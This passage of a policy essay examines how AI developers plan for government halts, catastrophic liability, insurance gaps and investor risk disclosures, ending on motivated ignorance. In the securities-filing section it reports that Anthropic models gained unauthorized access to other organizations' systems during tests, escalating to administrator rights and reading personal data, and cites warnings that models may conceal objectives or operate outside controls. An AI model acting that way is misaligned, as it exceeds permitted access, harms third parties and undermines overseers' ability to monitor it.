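The objection is right that developers have clearly thought about this future, and in public, so they can't claim that it was unforeseeable. But a call for regulation mostly concerns what the government should do, while the practical questions about a halt concern the company. The developer that received the June order supported the government's power to withdraw models, yet it could not separate the customers it had to cut off from those it could keep.

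Developers ask for the rules that would be easiest for them to accept. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want limits that apply to everyone, which would preserve the companies' relative positions. This doesn't make the proposals insincere, since rules for everyone are also safer than rules for one company. But it does mean that they leave out the harsher cases, in which an order applies to one developer alone or a pause lasts for years. Amodei's belief that a full pause would be a mistake is no reason not to plan for one, just as banks write living wills to prepare for a failure they don't want.

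The trial runs are better evidence of planning than the calls for laws, because a 14-day wait makes a company work out which models count, which research has to stop and who can tell whether it has stopped. The grades below use the four-step scale and cover only published statements, so private plans could raise any of them.

| Future | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A government bars one company's model | At least mentioned | Anthropic has a plan to prevent another order, and published none for obeying it selectively when access returned |
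| A law limits everyone's pace | Incomplete plan | Anthropic's trial wait has a trigger and an action, and embedded evaluators could check it; who is in charge is unknown |
| States agree on a pause | At least mentioned | The employees asked governments to develop the tools, and Amodei's third step is for governments |
| A developer stops for good | At least mentioned | Amodei promises to stop, without a test in that promise for when |

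Computing contracts are the most awkward item for all four futures, because a developer can't rewrite them alone once an order arrives. It could ask for better terms in new contracts, such as the right to suspend payments during a government halt or to resell the capacity. Suppliers would charge for those terms, and the developer's board could use the price to estimate roughly how likely the suppliers think a halt is.

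## Plans for paying for the harm

A developer whose model caused a disaster might lose earnings because of a halt and also have to pay a court judgment from money it already has. Safety frameworks are mainly about preventing disasters. Whether they should also cover paying for one depends partly on how much the law could make a developer pay, which for the largest harms is far less than the damage.

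### Four ways to make a developer pay

Many injury suits allege negligence, which requires the victim to show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and so caused the harm. With AI, another person often acts between the model's answer and the injury, which makes duty and cause hard to prove. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, for example, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

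A victim suing under product liability has to show that the product was defective, but not always that the company was careless. Some American courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Others weigh the risks of its design against the cost of a safer one, which is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care. Under either test, the victim must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

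Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts generally apply this rule to activities that aren't in common use and that remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful. Training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might meet that description, but selling a chatbot to the general public fits it poorly.

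Governments can also impose fines, but the money goes to the government, not to victims. The $1 million maximum per violation under California's SB 53 hardly matters to a company of Anthropic's size. Penalties under older laws can be larger. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) says the penalties could reach billions of dollars. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

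### The judgment-proof problem

A company can't pay more than it has, whatever the legal theory. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this inability to pay affects behavior before an accident.

Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that spending, and *L* the loss if one happens. Society does best when the company chooses *x* to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But if the company's assets *y* are smaller than *L*, it can lose at most *y*. A company that is liable for any harm it causes and cares only about its expected costs will therefore minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Each dollar of care then saves the company less than it saves society, so the company takes too little care. It may also take up an activity it would have avoided if it had to bear the whole loss.

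The invented developer from earlier has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, or $10 billion a year on average. If it is worth $1 trillion, it can pay at most that much, which averages $1 billion a year. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear the other $9 billion.

Now suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It is worth up to $5 billion a year to the public. What it is worth to the company depends on the liability rule:

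| Yearly cost of the safeguard (invented numbers) | If the company pays for any harm it causes | If the company pays only when it was careless |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | Buys it | Buys it |
| $0.8 billion | Does not buy it | Buys it |
| $3 billion | Does not buy it | Does not buy it |

If the company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the safeguard cuts its expected liability by only $0.5 billion. Under a negligence rule, buying the safeguard removes the full $1 billion of expected liability, provided courts treat it as part of reasonable care. Shavell finds that negligence gives a poorly funded company a stronger reason to be careful, although this incentive also fails once the company's assets are low enough. The advantage depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

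The example also overstates how much the developer could pay. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe would destroy much of that value before any victim collected. Anthropic's market value is well over $1 trillion, but its cash, credit and the proceeds of its share sale came to about $228 billion. If that were all it could pay, its expected liability in the example would fall to about $0.23 billion a year. Victims would also compete with suppliers, to whom Anthropic has promised about $900 billion. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually rank alongside other unsecured creditors.

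### The lawsuits so far

The leading cases concern suicides and other deaths, and so far they have mostly produced settlements and early rulings. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024, alleging that her 14-year-old son's long and intimate conversations with chatbots led to his suicide. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) concludes from the case that a court may treat a chatbot as a product, and not just as a service or a form of expression. The parties settled before a jury could decide whether this product was defective.

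The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* similarly argues that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In February 2026 a California court brought twelve such cases together. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. By July OpenAI faced about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's courtroom report, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

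Chatbot makers have fewer legal defenses than social media companies did. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's maker supplies the system that writes the text. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defense for chatbots. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the ruling was about overlap with cases in state court, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was at fault.

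Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under a different legal theory, mainly alleging that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints cite the Hugging Face breach and the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing to safety research. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These suits are closer to what a safety framework covers than the suicide cases are, and they show that a broken safety promise can itself become grounds for a claim.

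Character.AI, a defendant that ran short of money, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and a starting bid of $20 million for the assets. If the sale brought in only $20 million and the company had nothing else to distribute, creditors as a group would get less than 40 cents on the dollar, even before bankruptcy costs. Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

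The lawsuits may not have caused the failure. The company told the court that it failed because of high development costs, while its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Either way, the result is much the same for anyone with an unpaid claim. Garcia's decision to sue Google as well matches one of the remedies Shavell lists, extending liability to parties that have money and some control over the party that caused the harm.

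### Which bills developers backed

The fullest record of developers' views on liability comes from California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill about models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version would have let the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to drop most of that power and instead hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened. Courts would then count the quality of a company's safety plan for or against it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and that liability would give companies a reason to find out. After amendments, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

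OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation and push talent out of the state, and that the federal government should handle national security risks. Meta objected that the bill would make developers of open-weight models responsible for what other people did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed the following year, sets fines for breaking its disclosure rules but gives victims no new right to damages.

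Anthropic's 2024 reasoning has merit for harms a developer can afford to pay for. It is weakest for the catastrophes the bill was about, because Anthropic was then worth less than $20 billion and could have paid for only a small part of one. Inspection before harm occurs doesn't depend on a company's wealth, which is why Shavell lists direct safety regulation among the remedies. Anthropic's more recent call for a regulator that can block a release is better suited to such catastrophes.

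In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would begin at roughly the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's own governance framework. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed it because it thought companies should be accountable as well as transparent.

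Proposals in Congress would expand AI developers' liability for harm, restrict state AI laws, or do both. A bipartisan group of senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

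The wording of such a clause could matter more to victims than the new duty. Most of the private suits rest on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products. If Congress overrode only laws written for AI, those suits could continue. A broader clause could end them, and victims would then need a federal right to sue.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue a company because its fault led to harm from AI. The directive would have let courts order the company to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that its fault caused the AI's harmful output. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

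The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and victims don't have to prove fault. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

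The new directive also removes an option that let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items. This helps victims when the producer can pay the damages, but the directive does little about larger harms because it does not require producers to hold insurance or reserves.

### Insurance and other ways to close the gap

A company could in principle insure against losses it can't pay, but it has little reason to. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear. For the hypothetical $1 trillion developer, the share would be 90%.

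Insurers are also reducing their cover for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, but businesses that lose their cover have more reason to ask the developer to bear the loss. Anthropic already warns investors about the limits of insurance capacity.

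Governments could make insurance compulsory. The developer would then pay a premium that reflects the whole expected loss, which would make it think harder about whether to build a risky model. If the insurer can check the developer's safeguards and charge less for better ones, the developer also has a reason to improve them. Otherwise, it has less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured, because the insurer covers the losses. Shavell describes a utility with $200 million in assets that must hold a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. With that much coverage, the utility might skip safety inspections or staff training that its insurer could not monitor. Embedded evaluators of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow could give an insurer much of the information it needs.

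Requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of money is simpler, but Shavell (2004) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such a rule can keep out companies with worthwhile activities but few assets. In AI, it would favor the largest developers, so a large developer's support for it would be hard to interpret.

No private policy could cover $10 trillion, since the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them. The American nuclear industry offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys insurance for its own site, now $500 million, and all operators must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, a reason that the rivals of a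 careless AI developer currently lack. But the act also limits the industry's liability, so most of the cost of an enormous accident would still fall on the public.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay, after smaller accidents, for the harm they couldn't pay for after a catastrophe. In the invented example, that unpaid harm averages $9 billion a year. If the same carelessness also had a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident, a court could add $90 billion to the damages for that accident, and the developer's expected liability would match the expected harm. The company could afford this penalty, but courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. American constitutional limits on punitive damages would probably also be an obstacle.

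### Whether a safety plan should say who pays

OpenAI and Anthropic both define how bad an event must be to count as severe or catastrophic, but these definitions don't commit either company to pay for the harm. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires a framework to cover compensation.

A developer could reasonably say that plans to pay for harm don't belong in its planning documents. Money can't undo mass deaths, so prevention deserves the space. The company couldn't keep a promise to pay for damage that exceeded its resources, and legislatures and courts decide who pays anyway. Investors can read about reserves and insurance in the company's accounts. Lawyers would also worry about giving plaintiffs evidence, and a generous compensation fund might make managers feel that the company had dealt with the problem.

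The strongest case for these plans concerns disasters a developer could survive. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $20 billion would be a catastrophe under most frameworks, and a large developer could pay for much of it. Lawsuits take years, so a commitment to pay early would matter to people who had lost their homes or businesses. Stating in advance who would pay would also improve decisions made before a disaster. Anthropic's risk reports weigh a model's benefits to the world against its dangers, and readers could judge that comparison better if they knew how much of the loss the company would bear.

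A narrower argument fits the definition of a blind spot more closely. A large court judgment, like a price war, could use up the money for promised safeguards while the models were still in use or their weights still needed guarding. So even a developer that rejects any duty to discuss compensation has to explain how it would keep its safeguards funded after a large judgment.

The four steps would apply to liability as follows:

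| Step | What the document would contain |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about liability, compensation, reserves or insurance |
| Mentioned | An acknowledgment that damage could exceed what the company can pay |
| Handled by an exception | A rule that lets the company cut safety spending while it pays a large judgment |
| Planned for | A size of loss that triggers action, money set aside for it, and a named officer who releases the money |

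A plan could be workable even if it covered only part of the loss. It could state how much damage the company can pay for, what insurance it holds, and the level of damage above which it expects the public to pay. The finance chief could manage early payments to victims, and the board could protect a separate budget for security and monitoring. The plan would also have to say which of these gets funded first, because both would need the same cash after a disaster.

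## What developers tell investors about the same futures

Anthropic's safety policy does not commit the company to paying for a catastrophe, but in its securities filing Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. Someone at the company has therefore considered how large the losses could be. A company that describes a future to investors can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it, so securities filings are a useful test of what developers know.

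A warning to investors doesn't prove that the people who wrote the safety framework considered the same future, or that anyone at the company thinks it is likely.

### Why companies list so many risks

The SEC requires companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and discourages generic ones. Since 2020, a company whose risk factors run past 15 pages has had to add a short summary and put generic risks under a separate heading at the end. Long lists are still normal because companies face much heavier legal penalties for omitting risks than for listing too many.

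Buyers who sue over a registration statement under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company has few defenses, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages can't exceed the offering price. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, so buyers could claim up to $81.3 billion. By comparison, California's maximum penalty is $1 million for each breach of a safety framework.

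Companies face less legal risk for leaving information out of documents other than registration statements. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. Investors must identify a company statement that the omission made misleading. An investor who sued over a gap in a safety framework would face that harder test.

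Warnings also protect a company when its forecasts turn out wrong, because courts may dismiss a suit over an optimistic statement if specific warnings accompanied it. But a company can't safely describe something as a mere possibility after it has happened. After Google discovered in 2018 that a bug had exposed the data of Google+ users, its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court revived the resulting shareholder suit in 2021, and Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million in 2024. Anthropic seems to avoid this problem by acknowledging that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

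### Whether the warnings carry information

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies' risk disclosures did inform readers, though companies could have simply listed every risk. The study used American annual reports from the first years after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in them, in 2005. It compared how much each company wrote about several types of risk, such as financial and legal risk, with other evidence of its exposure. Riskier companies wrote more, and they wrote more about the types of risk they faced. When a company disclosed more than its circumstances predicted, its share price tended to fall and its shares became more volatile.

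Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) studied wording instead of length in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*. They measured how specific a risk-factor section was by using software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, as a share of its words. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better at judging those companies' risks.

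In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared American companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Most companies reuse their wording, so a change may be informative. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their reports least, and bet against those that changed them most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out and adjusted only over the following months, which suggests most investors had not noticed the changes.

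Specific wording and recent changes in a warning are better evidence that managers take a risk seriously than the mere presence of the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's lawyers list 95% of the risks its managers take seriously and 80% of those they consider remote. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that managers take a certain risk seriously should raise that estimate only to 54% on finding the risk listed. If the company writes in specific detail about 60% of the serious risks and 10% of the remote ones, finding such detail should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

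All three studies examine annual reports and mostly ordinary business risks, whose effects can appear in share prices within months. The studies can't show whether a warning about a global catastrophe is informative.

### What Anthropic told investors

SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026) counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages in the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October. News reports have quoted only a small part of them, so a subject missing from the coverage may still be in the filing.

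Anthropic warns that cheaper rivals may force it to cut the price of its tokens, as Kahn reported, and that it must increase revenue quickly to meet its computing commitments. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that failing to meet some obligations could put the company in default on others, force it to repay debt sooner and endanger its access to computing. A reverse stress test would trace the same chain of events, but would also have to identify how large a fall in prices would start it.

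*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns about distillation. Competitors that copy its models this way could launch products at lower cost and reproduce the models' abilities without their safety controls. The warning would apply whether or not the copy's weights were open.

The bluntest statement about open models came from the chief executive of the food-waste company Mill, who told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open-source models were already as good (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)).

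Zhou reports a warning that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. This is Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, put in commercial terms. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The speed limit Amodei wants Congress to impose would restrict that work. He can consistently support a limit that also binds his rivals, but a limit on Anthropic alone would be close to the worst case for its shareholders.

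Anthropic tells investors that government restrictions like the June order against its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models could return, last longer or cover more models. It also admits that its measures for complying with export controls have not always worked, and that it has itself reported some violations to the authorities. The admission matters because Anthropic could obey the June order only by cutting off every customer.

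The filing also covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic refused a term that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns that, however the case ends, the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. Nolan also lists possible nationalization among the political risks.

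**Catastrophic harm.** Anthropic writes that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

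Anthropic warns that no single insurer may have enough capacity to cover a disaster, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either. This comes close to admitting that the company would be unable to pay the damages it owed after a large enough catastrophe. Shareholders are partly protected, because they can lose only what they invested and the public would bear the rest. Securities law requires companies to disclose the risks investors face, so a company can comply fully without discussing who else would pay.

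**Relying on AI to build AI.** Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model could undermine this work, introduce weaknesses into its systems or the training of later models, or operate outside its controls. Nolan also quotes a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Human reviewers might also be unable to keep up with the work that models do by themselves.

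The most informative passage on this subject may be the warning, added on November 2 in the first amendment to Anthropic's registration statement, that the company might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, companies usually amend a registration statement to answer the SEC's comments or update their accounts, and this amendment was mainly an update. *Lazy Prices* suggests paying attention to changes like the added warning. Investors got it eight days before the company said it had met the threshold. The duty to keep a prospectus accurate during a sale probably helped produce that early notice. The safety policy has no comparable deadline, since its risk reports can be six months apart.

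SiliconANGLE guest columnist Jason Bloomberg argued on October 30 that Anthropic's long list left out diseconomies of scale, meaning that the company's cost per unit of output might rise as it grows. The high price of the short-notice computing behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss is at least a temporary example of this problem. Anthropic did warn that it had previously underestimated its need for computing, so it had covered one cause of rising costs without using the term.

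### Unusual candor or understatement

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" and thinks Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. The filing's risk factors contain 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Length alone is weak evidence of candor, because Meta's filing dates from 2012 and companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The admissions are better evidence. For example, Anthropic concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, which critics and plaintiffs could quote after any accident.

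Mowshowitz read the same document and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger. He complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

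The sentence about extinction supports him. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes them to people inside and outside the company, without saying whether Anthropic shares them. Yet Nolan notes that its chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The company's lawyers could reply that one executive's guess is not a corporate estimate, and that a number nobody can support might itself mislead investors. That is a fair reason to omit the number, but Anthropic could still have written that its own leaders consider the danger serious.

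Both readings are partly right because they concern different passages. Anthropic's filing is candid about past events, and specific by the standard of Hope, Hu and Lu. It describes the June order, the break-ins by its models and a hacking campaign in September 2025 that used Claude against about 30 targets. It is vaguer about the worst outcomes and what the company would give up to avoid them. Yet Anthropic announced its voluntary delays eleven days after its shares began trading. Either the filing had understated how far the company would go for safety, as Mowshowitz suspected, or the company changed its mind.

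Despite the warnings, Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. That price is weak evidence of how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Selling the shares wouldn't protect anyone from the end of the world, so even an investor who took the warning seriously would have little reason to pay less for them. A share price can reflect the risk of lawsuits, price wars and government orders much better.

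### Other developers' filings

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in June 2026 and had not decided when to sell shares, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Parekh wrote that by late October, people expected the sale in 2027. SEC rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, the public can't read which risks it described to regulators as material.

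Alphabet has warned investors about AI for longer, saying in its annual report for 2018 that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might hurt its brands and reduce demand. That warning is about reputation more than survival, which suits a company that earned more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue from online advertising. Alphabet also rents out computing. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the first filing and the amendment a week later. A price war among AI developers would reduce what Alphabet earns from selling access to Gemini, but its cloud business could gain from more usage, unless customers such as Anthropic became unable to pay.

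SpaceX, which owns xAI, is in a similar position. It went public under the same liability rules as Anthropic, but it also earns money from rockets and satellite internet. Kahn lists its AI arm among the four suppliers to which Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion. An order to pause training would stop xAI's work and might reduce its largest computing customers' need for the machines they rent. Its risk factors are likely to contain less about the company's survival than Anthropic's, even if its managers are equally worried about AI.

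Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong law makes companies and their directors liable to investors for untrue statements in a prospectus, including material omissions. For both companies, some of the futures that threaten their business had already begun. The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over copyright in September 2025. Both companies give away the weights of major models, so open-weight competition is partly a result of their own strategy. The business risk is that customers will run the free models without paying.

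These differences make it hard to rank the companies by candor. A short warning from Alphabet about a halt to AI development could fairly describe a modest risk, but the same warning from Anthropic would be seriously incomplete.

### The futures and the documents

Anthropic has published every type of document needed for a comparison, and the table below rates them on the four-step scale. "At least mentioned" means the document mentions the event and may say more about it in passages that nobody has reported. "At most mentioned" means the document contains no plan for the event. Entries are marked "unknown" because of redactions.

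A risk factor can rarely score higher than "mentioned". SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language about their precautions from risk factors, because it can make a danger look smaller. The last column therefore shows what Anthropic foresaw, but readers can't use it to criticize the filing for lacking plans.

The gap is widest in the row on cheaper models. Anthropic describes to investors how a loss of revenue could make it lose access to computing, but its safety policy does not cover how it would pay for its safeguards in that case. In the row on AI research, by contrast, the safety policy goes much further than a warning. Anthropic therefore plans in detail for some of the dangers it describes to investors, and the missing plans mostly concern events that would take away its money or its permission to operate.

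| Future | Safety framework | Risk report | Essays and public statements | Securities filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely available models give attackers similar abilities | Handled by an exception | At least mentioned | Mentioned | At least mentioned |
| Cheaper models cut the company's revenue | Absent | Unknown | At least mentioned | At least mentioned |
| A government bars the company's models | At most mentioned | Unknown | At least mentioned | At least mentioned |
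| A law limits every developer's pace | At most mentioned | Unknown | Incomplete plan | At least mentioned |
| Damages exceed what the company can pay | At most mentioned | Unknown | At least mentioned | At least mentioned |
| AI takes over much of the work of building AI | Planned for, with delays handled by an exception | At least mentioned | Incomplete plan | At least mentioned |

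## Motivated ignorance: definition, experiments and a formal model

Motivated ignorance means not knowing something one could have learned, because one would rather not know it. For example, a company may warn investors that falling prices might ruin it without knowing how far prices would have to fall. An analyst could work that out in a few weeks, so if nobody has asked for the figure, one possible reason is that nobody wants to see it. Economists have studied motivated ignorance in laboratories for about twenty years, and Roland Bénabou of Princeton has modeled how a related habit, denying bad news, could spread through a company.

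### Telling it apart from its neighbors

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research from economics and psychology, sets two conditions for active information avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and would turn it down even if it were free. The second condition excludes rational inattention, which means skipping information because getting it would take more time or money than it seems worth.

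Their idea of avoidance also includes people who misread or forget bad news they have already received. Self-deception is a better name for this, because those people had the knowledge and then distorted or lost it.

| | Does the person know? | Why the subject is missing from the plan | What would probably change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated ignorance | No, but they know how to find out | They would rather not know | A reason to expect good news |
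| Strategic silence | Yes | Publishing it would be costly | A safe way to disclose it |
| Self-deception | They had the evidence | They explained it away or forgot it | Someone who keeps bringing it up |
| Rational inattention | No | Finding out seemed too expensive | Cheaper information |
| Plain error | No | They never thought of it, or got it wrong | Someone pointing it out |

All five can produce the same gap in a published plan.

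Motivated ignorance can serve a good purpose. *Embodied Irrationality* gives the example of academic journals, which often hide authors' names from reviewers to keep the reviews fair.

### The test nobody orders

Suppose an executive at a gas heater company suspects that an old model leaks carbon monoxide. A laboratory could test it for $50,000, but she never orders the test. When a colleague asks why, she says the result is obvious.

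If she means that the heater obviously leaks, and she recalls the heater, she has done nothing wrong. She knew enough to act, and the test would only have delayed her. If she is sure that it leaks but keeps selling it, and skips the test so that no report exists for a lawyer to find, she knows about the leak and is practicing strategic silence.

Motivated ignorance is possible only when there is something left to learn. She might think a leak is likely but not certain, or not know how bad it is or how many homes it affects. If a university offered to run the test for free and she refused, cost could hardly be her reason. If customers had already complained and she had blamed their installers without checking, she would be deceiving herself about evidence she already had. If she had never seen a sign of trouble and thought the heater was obviously safe, she would just be mistaken.

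Her excuse is easier to judge by what she does next. Suppose a recall costs $10 million, and leaving leaky heaters in people's homes would cost the company $100 million. A recall is then the cheaper choice whenever the chance of a leak is above 10%, so someone who is 95% sure the heaters leak doesn't need a test to justify one. If the executive calls the result too obvious to test, then carries on as though the question were open, she is contradicting herself to avoid both the test and the recall.

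People also avoid looking at what they already know. Golman and colleagues mention someone who knows that a bank account is empty and still won't log in to see the balance. An executive might likewise know about the leak but be unable to face the details, and so would remain ignorant of the number of homes.

American law treats some of these people as if they knew. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge when someone believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Turning down the university's offer might be such a step, but never thinking to ask for a test probably would not be.

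### Ignorance as a resource

If customers die, the heater executive can say that she didn't know. Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, argues in *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) that ignorance is a productive asset that can help institutions command resources, deny liability after a crisis, and claim expertise when nobody can predict what will happen. The article's main case is Ketek, an antibiotic licensed by American regulators and linked to liver failure. McGoey suggests that in drug regulation, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to claim that they knew the least.

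In *Strategic unknowns*, McGoey (2012) calls cultivating such gaps in knowledge "perhaps the greatest resource" for people subject to power as well as for those who hold it.

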